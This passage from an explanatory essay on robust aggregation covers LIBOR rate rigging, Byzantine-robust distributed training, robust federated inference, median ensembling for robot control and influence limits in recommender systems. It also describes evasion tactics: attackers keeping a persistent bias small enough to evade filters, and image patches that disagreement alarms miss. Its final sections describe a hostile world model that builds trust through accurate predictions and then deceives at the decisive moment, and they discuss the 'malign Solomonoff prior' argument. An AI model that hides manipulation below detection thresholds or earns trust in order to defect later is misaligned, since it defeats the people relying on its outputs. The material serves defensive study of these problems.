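The court said there was ample evidence on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes. Prosecutors decided that a retrial would not be in the public interest, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *Response to Supreme Court judgment* (2025). On 7 October 2026 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of five more traders and submitters because of the same misdirection and other legal errors, according to the Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Court of Appeal praises CCRC as five city traders’ convictions are quashed* (2026). Two days later it also quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader who had pleaded guilty, and said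 it would give its reasons later (Harris-Davison, *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned*, 2026). None of these rulings concerned the regulators' findings against the banks.

Hayes admitted asking for numbers that favoured his trades, but said he wanted only numbers within the range of rates at which the bank could borrow. The UK Supreme Court accepted that such a range typically existed, so two different submissions could both be true. A rule that looks for outliers can miss this kind of influence, because a submitter can choose the end of the range that suits a trader and still report an ordinary-looking number.

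### Why a discarded submission still matters

Suppose sixteen banks honestly submit the numbers 1 to 16, and the calculation drops the four lowest and four highest. The table shows what happens when some of the banks submit 100 instead.

| Banks that submit 100 | Submissions left in the average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 to 12 | 8.5 |
| The bank at 5 | 6 to 13 | 9.5 |
| The banks at 5, 6 and 7 | 8 to 15 | 11.5 |
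| The bank at 16 | 5 to 12 | 8.5 |
| The banks at 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 | 10 to 16, and one 100 | 23.9 |

When the bank at 5 submits 100, the calculation drops the 100. It drops only the four highest submissions, so the 13 now stays in. The average loses a 5 and gains a 13, so it rises by (13 − 5)/8 = 1. The bank at 16 can't raise the result because its submission was already among the top four, but it could lower the result to 7.5 by submitting 0.

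The bank at 5 gains nothing by submitting 100 instead of 13, because either number raises the average to 9.5. Submitting 13 also attracts no attention when three honest banks have submitted more. A manipulator who can predict the cut-off therefore has a reason to stop there. Eisl and colleagues describe earlier work by Connan Snider and Thomas Youle, who predicted that submissions would bunch around the cut-offs and found evidence that they did.

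Four colluding banks can raise the result to 12.5 at most, because the calculation drops all four of their submissions and averages only honest ones. If five banks collude, one false submission gets into the average, and the result has no upper limit. The breakdown point is therefore five banks out of sixteen. How far a smaller group can move the rate depends on how far apart the honest submissions are. If all the honest banks had submitted 8.5, four colluding banks could not have moved the rate.

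The same thing can happen with real submissions. On 29 June 2012, the seven banks on the Australian dollar panel submitted rates from 3.90 to 4.03 percent for three-month loans. The calculation dropped the highest and lowest and averaged the rest, which gave 4.004 percent. If the lowest bank had submitted 4.03 instead, the calculation would still have discarded its number, but Eisl and colleagues calculate that the rate would have been 0.8 basis points higher, at 4.012 percent.

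### How far one bank or several could move the rate

To find out how far banks could move a rate on a typical day, Eisl and colleagues took the actual submissions for three-month rates on 1,895 days between January 2005 and June 2012. For each day they raised the lowest one, two or three submissions to match the highest and recalculated the rate. The table gives the average change in basis points.

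| Panel | Colluding banks | Plain mean | Trimmed mean (actual rule) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar LIBOR, 7–8 banks | 1 | 1.46 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| | 3 | 3.28 | 3.47 | 3.82 |
| US dollar LIBOR, 16–18 banks | 1 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| | 3 | 1.88 | 1.50 | 1.14 |
| Euribor, about 40 banks | 1 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| | 3 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

These figures describe what banks could have done, not what they did, and were calculated as if every recorded submission were honest. For US dollar LIBOR, trimming reduced one bank's influence by about 40 percent compared with a plain mean. A median would have reduced it by about another 40 percent, but neither rule eliminates it.

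Even a shift of less than half a basis point can do harm when the positions are large enough. In September 2008 Deutsche Bank calculated that it stood to gain or lose €68 million for each basis point that LIBOR or Euribor moved. If all of that exposure had been to the three-month dollar rate, a shift of 0.45 basis points would have been worth about €30 million. The aggregation rule limits how far a bank can move the rate, but not how much it can bet on the movement. Whether a cap removes the incentive to cheat therefore depends on how much the manipulator stands to gain per unit of influence.

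The cap was also weakest when markets were most fragile. Before July 2007, three banks could have moved the dollar rate by an average of 0.16 basis points. From then until June 2012, they could have moved it by an average of 2.15 basis points, because the banks' submissions were further apart. Around the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008, the highest dollar submission was more than 100 basis points above the lowest.

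The median's advantage over the trimmed mean depends on how the submissions cluster. With the evenly spaced submissions from 1 to 16, the two move equally far, from 8.5 to 9.5 with one false submission and to 11.5 with three. In the Australian example from June 2012, the median would have risen by one basis point, compared with 0.8 for the trimmed mean. The median does better on most panels because real submissions tend to cluster in the middle, so shifting it by one place changes its value little.

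In Eisl and colleagues' calculation, the plain mean appears to be the safest rule and the median the worst when three banks collude on the small Australian panel. They point out that three false values among seven or eight skew the distribution so much that the median no longer helps. But the calculation caps false submissions at the highest real one, which makes the plain mean look safer than it is. Without that cap, three banks could push the plain and trimmed means as high as they liked, while the median could never exceed the highest honest submission. Their conclusion that such a panel needs more members holds with or without the cap.

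Another proposal was to trim the submissions as before and then publish one of the remaining ones at random. A bank could still move the expected result by changing which submissions survived the trim. When the bank at 5 submits 100, the draw is from 6 to 13 instead of 5 to 12, so the expected result rises by 1 even though the bank's own submission can't be drawn. Eisl and colleagues found in the data that a random draw left the average effect of manipulation almost unchanged and made the outcome more variable. The HM Treasury review overlooked this displacement when it said manipulation would be unlikely to succeed because no bank could be sure that the calculation would use its submission. The review still expressed doubts about the proposal, because a random draw would have made LIBOR more volatile.

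### When the whole panel has a reason to understate

Traders wanted the rate to go up on some days and down on others. During the financial crisis, banks also had a reason to keep their submissions low. Each bank's submission was public, and a high one suggested that other lenders considered the bank risky.

The press noticed that Barclays was submitting higher rates than other banks and asked whether it was short of cash. Barclays believed the other banks' submissions were too low. Between September 2007 and May 2009, its managers told staff to lower the bank's submissions to avoid bad publicity. The Financial Services Authority notes that Barclays' submissions nevertheless remained high compared with those of other banks.

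Bonaldi (2024) estimates a lower bound for what LIBOR would have been without misreporting. At the worst of the crisis, the published rate was on average 25 basis points below that bound. That gap is more than ten times the average shift that three colluding banks could have produced in the crisis years. Bonaldi attributes the systematic misreporting from 2007 to 2010 mainly to banks' wish to look creditworthy, not to their trading positions.

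This was a shared error, and trimming can make such an error worse. If twelve of sixteen banks understate their borrowing costs enough, the four honest banks have the highest submissions, so the calculation drops them. This can happen without coordination, because each bank has the same reason to understate. The banks may also have coordinated. The University of Amsterdam's *UvA economists crack Libor and Euribor scandals as cartels* (2017) describes research showing that whole groups of panel banks could have formed cartels, and that the rates remained vulnerable to this after the first reforms.

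### From estimates to transactions

In 2012, the HM Treasury review recommended reforms that mostly concerned the banks' submissions, not the formula. Banks would support their numbers with records of actual transactions, and LIBOR would end for currencies and loan periods with too few transactions to check against. Individual submissions would stay private for three months, so that a bank could no longer use them to reassure the market that day. The review also recommended regulating the process by law and appointing a new administrator.

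It decided against calculating LIBOR from transactions alone. At many maturities, banks made so few unsecured loans to one another that a handful at unusual rates could move the result. If lending stopped during a crisis, the administrator might have to keep publishing an old rate.

Regulators eventually avoided this problem by switching to busier markets. The last LIBOR panel, for the US dollar, closed in June 2023. Its main replacement is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates from overnight loans backed by US government debt. SONIA, which the Bank of England calculates from overnight unsecured borrowing, is the main replacement in sterling contracts. Both rates still cap the influence of extreme values. The dollar rate is a median weighted by loan size, and SONIA is a trimmed mean, weighted the same way, that keeps the middle half.

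Basing the rate on transactions made it more expensive to manipulate. A panel bank could submit any plausible estimate for free, but someone who wants to move a transaction-based rate has to lend or borrow at a bad price, and in large amounts because the calculation weights loans by size. Transactions also help with the shared error that trimming could not detect, since they record what borrowers paid even when the borrowers would have preferred to report less. The remedy works only where there are enough transactions. It also changed what the dollar benchmark measures, because a rate on overnight loans backed by government debt contains almost none of the bank credit risk that LIBOR was supposed to reflect.

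## Training a model when some participants send false updates

LIBOR combined a panel's sixteen or so numbers into one, once a day. Training a machine learning model across many computers applies the same kind of rule to vectors of millions of numbers, over thousands of rounds. Each round starts from the result of the last, so small false contributions can build up, but the server that combines the contributions also gets many chances to observe each participant.

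The participants may be machines in a data centre, or hospitals and phone owners who want to train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, the server sends out the model's current parameters. Each participant uses its own data to compute a *gradient*, a vector with one number per parameter that points in the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. The server combines the gradients and takes a small step the other way:

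$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\gamma\,F(V_1,\dots,V_n).$$

Here $x_t$ stands for the parameters in round *t*, $V_i$ is the gradient from participant *i*, γ is the step size and *F* is the aggregation rule, normally the average. Researchers call a participant *Byzantine* if it may send anything, whether because of faulty hardware, bad data or malice. They usually assume the worst case, in which the Byzantine participants know the aggregation rule and everyone else's gradients, and cooperate with each other.

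### No weighted average is safe

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no fixed linear combination of the gradients, which includes every weighted average, tolerates even one Byzantine participant. Suppose the rule is $F=\lambda_1V_1+\dots+\lambda_nV_n$ and none of the weights is zero. If participant *n* wants the result to be some vector *U*, it sends

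$$V_n=\frac{U-\lambda_1V_1-\dots-\lambda_{n-1}V_{n-1}}{\lambda_n}.$$

The honest terms cancel and *F* equals *U*. For example, suppose five participants have equal weights, and the four honest ones send −2, −1, −1 and −3 for one parameter. The fifth can make the average 5 by sending 32. The server could prevent this by setting that participant's weight to zero, but it would have to know which participant to exclude.

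One alternative is to choose the gradient with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This works against one false gradient but not against two, because an accomplice can send an extreme vector that drags the centre of the group towards the other false gradient. Blanchard and colleagues therefore proposed *Krum*, which leaves the most distant gradients out of each total so that the accomplice's vector doesn't affect the choice. If *f* of the *n* participants are Byzantine, Krum adds up each gradient's squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours and selects the gradient with the lowest total.

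Krum's guarantee requires *n* to be greater than 2*f* + 2 and the noise in the honest gradients to be small compared with the gradient itself. Krum also uses only one participant's gradient in each round, but a variant called MultiKrum averages several of the gradients with the lowest totals.

### Medians and a moving centre

In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed two simpler rules, the coordinate-wise median and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean. These take the median or trimmed mean of each parameter separately. Only the trimmed mean needs an upper limit on the share of Byzantine participants.

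One experiment divided 60,000 images of handwritten digits among 40 machines and reversed the labels on two of them, so that a 0 became a 9, a 1 became an 8 and so on. When all the labels were correct, a simple model trained by plain averaging recognized 88.0 percent of test images. With the two bad machines, its accuracy fell to 76.8 percent. Replacing the average with the median kept accuracy at 87.2 percent, and using the trimmed mean kept it at 86.9 percent. The bad machines followed the protocol and sent gradients of ordinary size, so a check for absurd values could easily have missed them.

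A later rule, *centred clipping*, limits how far each gradient can pull the result away from a starting guess. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, start from a vector *v*, usually the previous round's result, and replace it with

$$v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i-v\rVert}\right),$$

where $x_i$ is what participant *i* sends and τ is the clipping radius. No participant can contribute more than τ/*n* to the move away from *v*. With values of −2, −1, −1, −3 and +1000, a starting guess of −1 and a radius of 2, the differences from the guess are −1, 0, 0, −2 and, after clipping, +2. Their average is −0.2, so the new result is −1.2.

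Because the centre moves with the training, the limits do not have to cover every value that an honest gradient might take, but someone still has to choose the radius. The theoretical guarantee is loose, since it holds only when at most 10 percent of participants are Byzantine and contains a constant of 4,000 that Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to reduce. The evidence that centred clipping works in practice therefore comes mainly from experiments.

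### How far the result can be from the honest average

A common measure makes these rules easier to compare. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call a rule *(f, κ)-robust* if, for any *n* vectors and every group *S* of *n* − *f* of them,

$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\rVert^2\;\le\;\kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar x_S\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the average of the group. The condition covers every possible group because the server does not know which participants are honest. In words, the squared error is at most κ times the variance of the honest vectors.

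They proved that the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which drops *f* values at each end, meets this condition with

$$\kappa=\frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right).$$

For ten participants, two of them Byzantine, this is 2 × 4/3, or about 2.67, so the result is at most about 1.6 standard deviations from the honest participants' average.

They also proved that no rule can have a κ below *f*/(*n* − 2*f*), which is 1/3 in this case. To see why, suppose the server receives eight zeros and two ones. If the eight zeros are the honest group, their variance is zero, so a rule with any finite κ must return 0. But the honest group could instead be the two ones and six of the zeros. Its average is 0.25 and its variance is 0.1875, so returning 0 gives a squared error of 0.0625, which is a third of the variance.

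The gap between 1/3 and 2.67 comes from the proof, not the trimmed mean. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) points out that published values of κ are only upper bounds, some of them loose, and defines κ* as the smallest value that works for a given rule. A short argument gives the exact κ* for the trimmed mean. Raising a value never lowers a trimmed mean, so two Byzantine participants raise it most by both sending enormous numbers. The rule drops these and the two lowest honest values, then averages the six highest honest ones. The average of six values out of eight can differ from the average of all eight by at most √(1/3) standard deviations. The same limit applies when the participants try to lower the mean, and it applies to each parameter separately, so κ* is 1/3, the lowest any rule can achieve.

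With the same numbers, Bareilles and colleagues bound κ* between 1 and about 7.8 for Krum, and between about 1.3 and 4.4 for MultiKrum averaging eight gradients. They were the first to prove that MultiKrum is robust, although practitioners had long preferred it to Krum.

A small κ isn't enough for accurate training, because the error also depends on how much the honest gradients differ. Allouah and colleagues show that if each participant computes its gradient from all of its data, training can reach a point where the squared length of the honest average gradient is at most 4κ*G*², plus a term that shrinks as the number of rounds grows. *G*² is an upper limit on the variance of the honest gradients. If all honest participants have the same data, *G* is zero and the 4κ*G*² term disappears.

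### Small distortions that add up

Participants usually compute each gradient from a small random sample of their data, so even honest gradients vary from round to round. If a false update falls within the normal spread of honest values, none of the rules above can distinguish it from an honest one. Such updates do harm by repeating the same bias across rounds.

Suppose random noise in the combined update to one parameter has a standard deviation of 1, and a minority of participants sends false updates that shift it by 0.05 in the same direction every round. That shift is too small to detect in a single round. Over 10,000 rounds, independent noise partly cancels and adds up to about 100, while the shift adds up to 500. Gradients from honest participants will counteract the shift as the model gets worse, but training can settle where the two balance instead of at the best model.

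Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this weakness affects any method whose result stays the same when the participants' identities are shuffled separately in each round. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum are all such methods, since each uses only the current gradients. For some problems, the error of such a method stays at least on the order of δσ²/μ however long training lasts. Here δ is the Byzantine share, σ² is the variance of the honest gradients and μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The error is larger when the loss is flatter, because the gradients then correct deviations from the minimum less strongly.

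One remedy is to have each participant send a running average of its own gradients, known as *momentum*. If the average covers roughly the last 100 rounds, the random spread among honest participants shrinks about tenfold. A consistent bias does not shrink, so a biased value that once fell within the honest spread now lies far outside it, and an attacker must use a much smaller bias to stay within the spread.

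Karimireddy and colleagues tested five rules on image recognition with 25 machines. Momentum generally improved all five, and centred clipping performed best in almost every test. The method requires the Byzantine participants to remain the same throughout training. If a different minority can misbehave in each round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm, even those with memory. The researchers suggest registering participants in advance so that nobody can change identity.

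### When honest participants differ

Momentum removes only the differences that come from random sampling. If one hospital treats patients with a disease that no other hospital sees, its gradients will differ from the rest in every round, just as a persistent attacker's would.

A coordinate-wise median can entirely discard the updates of honest participants whose data bear on different parameters. Suppose three such participants send the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which includes a third of each update, but the median is (0, 0, 0), which leaves the model unchanged.

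Karimireddy and colleagues found a similar effect in an experiment with no attackers. They made each handwritten digit half as common as the one before, so the two most common digits made up 75 percent of the images, and each of 16 machines computed its gradient from one image at a time. Training with Krum or either of two kinds of median stalled at 75 percent accuracy because the model learned only those two digits. The test images had the same imbalance, so the model did worse on rare digits than its overall accuracy suggests.

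Larger samples would have helped in that experiment because the machines drew from the same data, but they don't help when the data differ between machines. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, studied this case in two experiments. The first again made some digits rare and had no attackers among 20 machines. In the second, all digits were equally common, but five of 25 machines were Byzantine and copied the gradients of one honest machine. The copies give that machine's data too much weight, and no filter can recognize them as false because an honest machine sent the same gradients.

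The table shows test accuracy in percent. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. *Bucketing* means averaging the gradients in random pairs before applying the rule, much as median-of-means averages within blocks.

| Rule | Rare digits, no attackers | Same, with bucketing | Copied gradients | Same, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
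| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Krum and the two medians did worse than the plain average, which offers no protection, even when a fifth of the machines were attacking. The plain average did well here only because the copied gradients were of ordinary size, and it would fail against a participant who sends enormous values. Centred clipping limits such values and still did nearly as well as the plain average in both experiments, probably because it shortens an unusual gradient instead of discarding it.

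Bucketing helps because a pair of participants represents the whole data set better than one does. But one Byzantine participant corrupts its pair, so the share of corrupted inputs can double.

No aggregation rule can solve the problem completely. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that for any algorithm there are cases in which the squared length of the final gradient is at least of the order of δζ², where δ is the fraction of participants who are attackers and ζ² measures how much the honest participants' gradients differ because of their data. More rounds of training don't reduce this error. The server cannot distinguish an attacker's gradient from an unusual one sent by someone with rare data, so it has to treat them alike, which is wrong in one of the two cases.

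They also describe an exception for models large enough to fit every honest participant's data at once. The honest gradients then all approach zero as training nears the best model, so the disagreement that hid the attackers disappears. If the Byzantine share is small enough relative to the disagreement, training can reach the optimum. This helps less when participants want incompatible things from the model, because no model can then fit all of their data.

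Allouah and colleagues proposed *nearest neighbour mixing*, which replaces each gradient with the average of its *n* − *f* nearest neighbours, including itself, before applying another rule. They tested it on handwritten digits with very unevenly distributed data, 17 machines and four attackers. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0 percent accuracy. Under the worst of five attacks, mixing raised the trimmed mean's accuracy from 27.5 to 79.0 percent and Krum's from 10.2 to 70.1 percent.

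The theory does not explain the improvement for the trimmed mean. With these numbers, the guaranteed κ rises from about 3.9 for the trimmed mean alone to 11.9 after mixing, which weakens the guarantee, yet the results get much better. A rule's κ is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy in practice. Allouah and colleagues suggest that analyzing average cases instead of worst cases might explain the improvement. Even the best result was 19 points below the result of training without attackers.

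### Combining answers instead of gradients

Participants can also keep separate, fully trained models and combine only the answers. In *Robust Federated Inference*, Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025) study a server that sends each question to several clients and receives from each client a probability for every possible answer. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, one false reply among 17 can shift even the plain average for any answer by at most 1/17.

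A small shift in the combined probabilities can still change which answer is selected. Suppose the honest average gives three answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. A robust rule that returns 0.49, 0.50 and 0.01 is off by at most 0.01 on each answer but selects a different one. Dhasade and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean selects the same answer as the honest average if the gap between the two leading probabilities is large enough compared with the disagreement among clients. For 17 clients with four corrupted, their bound requires a gap of about 5.6 standard deviations. Because the gap can't exceed 1, the guarantee only covers questions on which the standard deviation is below about 0.18.

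They also trained a neural network to combine the replies. It transforms each reply separately, takes a trimmed mean of the transformed replies, and turns the result into a decision. During training, they repeatedly corrupted some of the replies so that the network would learn to decide correctly despite the corruption. The table gives each method's accuracy, in percent, under the worst of six attacks when four of 17 clients attack.

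| Rule | Photos, 10 classes | Photos, 100 classes | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 24.6 | 39.3 | 54.9 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 27.8 | 41.7 | 53.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.2 | 44.9 | 55.3 |
| Trained network with trimming | 48.2 | 49.6 | 77.5 |

The median and the trimmed mean added little protection beyond what the limits on probabilities already provided. Under one of the milder attacks, the plain average scored 78.8 percent on the photos with 100 classes, while the median scored 65.8 percent. The trained network improved on the best fixed rule by 4.7 to 22.2 points, but it requires labelled data on the server and loses a little accuracy when nobody attacks. Momentum does not help in this setting, because different clients may be corrupted for each question.

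### A robot that combines its own predictions

The components can also be predictions from a single model. Some robot controllers predict a short sequence of movements from each camera observation and predict a new sequence before finishing the old one. Several predictions then cover the same moment, and the controller usually takes a weighted average of them. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, 2026) replaces that average with a coordinate-wise median, which requires one line of code and no retraining.

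All the experiments were computer simulations, mostly of a robot arm doing tasks such as moving a can into a bin or fitting a square nut onto a peg. In the main setup, seven or eight predictions covered almost every moment. An attacker slightly altered the camera images for several observations in a row, then left the next few unchanged. Jiang recorded whether the combined movement stayed within the range of the predictions made from unaltered images.

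In the 53,704 time steps where some but fewer than half of the predictions were corrupted, the median never left that range. The mean left it in 81 to 93 percent of those steps, depending on the task and the amount of corruption. Only the figure for the mean is an empirical finding, because the result for the median was mathematically certain.

The largest improvement in task success came in a test that corrupted three of every seven observations. The robot arm put the can in the bin in 33.5 percent of 200 attempts with the mean and 67.5 percent with the median. Across 25 combinations of task, setup and level of corruption, the median was never worse than the mean and was significantly better in 15. Without any corruption, switching from the mean to the median changed the success rate by between −4 and +7 percentage points, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

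When more than half of the predictions were corrupted, the median usually fell outside the clean range too, but it tended to be closer to that range than the mean was. The median also helped when there was no attacker. Blank camera frames reduced the success rate on the can task from 100 to 51 percent with the mean, and using the median instead raised it to 69 percent. The median could not raise it further because a robot that sees nothing often proposes a wrong movement that is still within the clean range.

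Jiang also tested attacks that stayed within that range. In the nut task with three of every seven observations corrupted, the success rate was 83.5 percent when the attacker pushed the median as far as possible at each step, regardless of earlier steps, and 65.0 percent when the attacker pushed it consistently in one direction. As in distributed training, a bias too small to exceed the cap did more harm when it persisted.

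The median gave no protection against an image patch fixed in the robot's surroundings. The patch appeared in every observation and shifted all the predictions in almost the same way, so the success rate was 19 percent with either rule. Alarms triggered by disagreement among the predictions miss the patch for the same reason. Jiang tested two such alarms with a stronger patch that cut the success rate to 4 percent. One never went off, and the other went off in 2 percent of attempts.

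## Planning with many world models when one may be hostile

The attackers in distributed training did the most harm by repeating a small bias in every round. A world model can instead do harm by predicting accurately for a long time and then being badly wrong about the decision that matters most. We call such a model *hostile*, whether or not anyone designed it to behave this way. People usually trust a model in proportion to its past accuracy, so a hostile model gains influence as that decision approaches.

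### How a Bayesian mixture learns

A decision-maker who uses a *Bayesian mixture* gives each world model a prior weight and predicts with the weighted average of the models' predictions. After each observation, they multiply each model's weight by the probability that model assigned to what happened, then rescale the weights so they add up to one.

Let $w_i$ be the prior weight of model *i*, and let $M_i(x)$ be the probability it gives to the whole series of observations *x*. The mixture's probability for the same series is $\xi(x)=\sum_i w_iM_i(x)$, and the updated weight of model *i* is $w_i(x)=w_iM_i(x)/\xi(x)$. Rearranging gives

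$$\log\frac{M_i(x)}{\xi(x)}=\log\frac{w_i(x)}{w_i}\;\le\;\log\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

The inequality holds because no weight can exceed one. If the loss on each observation is minus the logarithm of the probability given to it, the left-hand side is the mixture's total loss minus model *i*'s. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits, and an observation given a probability of one half adds one bit.

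The bound applies to every model in the mixture, including the true one if it is there. If the true model's prior weight *w* is 1 percent, the mixture's total excess loss never exceeds 6.64 bits, however long it runs. If *w* is one in a million, the limit is about 20 bits. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) point out in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that predicting with only the most probable model usually gives a bound proportional to 1/*w* instead, which is far worse when *w* is one in a million.

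### One false prediction at the decisive moment

Suppose a sound model S and a hostile model H each have a prior weight of 1 percent. A third model has the other 98 percent and gives every outcome a probability of one half. S and H make identical predictions for 20 rounds, and in each round they both give a probability of 90 percent to the outcome that occurs.

In round 21, the decision-maker considers a plan that gains 150 if it works and loses 100 if it fails. S assigns failure a probability of 99.9 percent, H assigns it 0.1 percent, and the plan would in fact fail.

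| | Weight of S | Weight of H | Weight of third model | Excess loss compared with S, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% | 98% | 0 |
| After 5 rounds | 13.9% | 13.9% | 72.2% | 3.80 |
| After 10 rounds | 44.0% | 44.0% | 12.1% | 5.46 |
| After 20 rounds | 49.98% | 49.98% | 0.04% | 5.64 |
| After the plan fails | 99.86% | 0.10% | 0.04% | 6.64 |

Before round 21, the mixture gives the plan a 50 percent chance of success, so the plan's expected value is +25 and the decision-maker goes ahead. They lose 100, and H loses its weight only afterward. The bound holds throughout, because learning to ignore the third model added 5.64 bits of prediction error and H's false prediction added just one more. The bound limits the mixture's total prediction error, but not when the errors occur or how much damage they do.

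A cap on prior weights doesn't prevent this. In the example, a cap of 1 percent would reduce the third model's weight but leave S and H equal, so the decision in round 21 would be the same. The sound model may also be more complicated than the hostile one and start with less weight. If S starts at one in a million and H at one in ten thousand, both are far below the cap. As long as their predictions match, H keeps 100 times the weight of S, so it eventually has about 99 percent of the total.

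The decision-maker could reapply the cap after every update, but the cap would then also limit a true model that had gained weight by predicting accurately. And H could still determine the decision with only 1 percent of the weight if it predicted a large enough gain, like the one the stranger promises in Pascal's mugging.

### Whether a universal prior contains hostile models

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the *universal prior*, or Solomonoff prior, may contain hostile models that nobody put there. This mixture includes every computer program that can generate predictions and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. No computer can calculate it exactly, but many theorists treat it as an ideal for prediction with as few built-in assumptions as possible.

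Xu (2020) argues in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that many of the programs in the universal prior contain agents with preferences, and that those agents will try to influence the prior and will be able to. A short program can simulate a universe with simple laws, and intelligent life may evolve there. Its inhabitants might work out that people elsewhere use the universal prior to make decisions. They could then make their program's output match the data those people see, and change it only when a false prediction would serve their aims.

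These programs matter only if they have substantial weight compared with honest ones. An honest program that predicts a particular camera's images has to specify both the laws of physics and the camera's location, which may take many bits. In the comments on *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano suggests that a simulated civilization could write its message wherever a short program is most likely to read it, for example in the highest-energy events in its universe. Each bit removed from a program doubles its weight, so a program ten bits shorter has 1,024 times the weight. Few civilizations would have to try this, because if only one in a hundred does, the reduction in weight is equivalent to adding about 7 bits to the program.

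Michael Cohen objected in the same discussion that the inhabitants can't observe their program's output or find out which events affect it. In his example, the machine has 80 output instructions with three possibilities each, or about 10³⁸ combinations. The inhabitants can only guess among them, and Cohen thinks sensible agents wouldn't put much effort into guessing. Christiano replied that a randomly chosen output rule is also very unlikely to pick out one particular camera. The inhabitants could ignore the rules they can't influence and send their message through many channels at once. The dispute is largely about the relative lengths of programs nobody has written, so there is little evidence to settle it.

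Wyeth (2025) first rejected Christiano's argument that the universal prior is malign, but takes it more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. The universal prior does not specify that its data come from someone trying to make predictions, so an honest program needs extra bits to locate an observer. Simulators who care only about influencing decision-makers get most of that information without those extra bits. But their universe must also be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and have enormous computing power, and its inhabitants must care about influencing other universes. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is probably not hostile in practice, and leaves open whether the argument applies to the approximations a real machine would have to use.

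One commenter on Wyeth's post cited the loss bound as a reason not to worry. Another replied that a program with goals could wait indefinitely before making a false prediction. The example with S and H supports this reply, since H's false prediction added only one bit of loss. But H affected the plan's estimated chance of success so much because it had as much weight as S. With a thousandth of the weight, it would have raised that estimate only from 0.1 to about 0.2 percent.

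Matolcsi, in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the universal prior isn't essential to the argument. The practical problem doesn't depend on it, because a paid reviewer or a forecaster with a hidden interest can also build up a good record and then exploit it once.

### Influence that a source has to earn

Recommender systems face this problem because sellers can pay people to rate their products highly, or create fake accounts to do it. Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe an algorithm called the *influence limiter*, which gives each rater only as much influence as their record has earned. For each person who receives recommendations, it works as follows:

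1. When a rater rates an item, record how much the rating changes the system's prediction of whether the person will like it.
2. If the person later rates the item too, calculate how much that change reduced or increased the prediction error.
3. Before the rater's next rating takes effect, scale it down so that the most harm it could do is no more than the rater's net contribution so far plus a small starting allowance, *c*/*n*.

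A rater's total harm can therefore exceed their total help by at most *c*/*n*, so an attacker with *n* fake identities can do at most *c* net damage, whatever ratings they submit and whatever share of the other raters are honest. A median, by contrast, fails once the attackers outnumber the honest raters.

The drawback is that the system ignores much of what new honest raters know. In a simplified example, suppose each rating would reduce the error by 0.5 at full strength, and the limiter multiplies this effect by the rater's credit until the credit reaches 1. The credit grows by half with each item. With *c* = 1 and *n* = 100, it starts at 0.01 and takes 12 items to reach 1, and the system misses about 4.7 units of error reduction in that time. With *n* = 10,000, it takes 23 items and the system misses about 10.4 units.

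Squaring the number of fake identities roughly doubles the loss, which fits the theorem that the limiter discards at most on the order of log(*n*/*c*) information from each honest rater. Resnick and Sami also proved that any rule with the same protection must discard at least that order of information in the worst case, because an informed rater is hard to distinguish from a random guesser until both have rated many items. A system that could withstand an unlimited number of fake identities would have to ignore honest raters completely, so no useful system can do it.

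The limiter gives credit only for changes to the prediction, so the order in which hypotheses arrive matters. If H and S make the same prediction, the first to arrive gets the credit, and the second gets none because it changes nothing.

The limiter's protection also depends on what it measures. If it measures prediction error, H can earn enough credit from 20 accurate predictions about trivial matters to make one false prediction about something vital. If it measures consequences, and those 20 predictions improved decisions by a total of 20 units, H can do at most slightly more than 20 units of damage to the plan that stood to lose 100. Measuring consequences, however, requires knowing the stakes of each decision beforehand.

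This is a *lifetime cap*, which limits a source's net harm over all decisions. A *per-decision cap* limits the harm in each decision separately. With a limit of 0.01 per item, a rater who distorts 10,000 items can still do 100 units of damage. A lifetime cap prevents this while letting reliable sources gain influence, but it also lets a source use all the influence it has gained to do harm in a single decision. A decision-maker who is worried about both gradual damage and a large one-time harm needs both caps.

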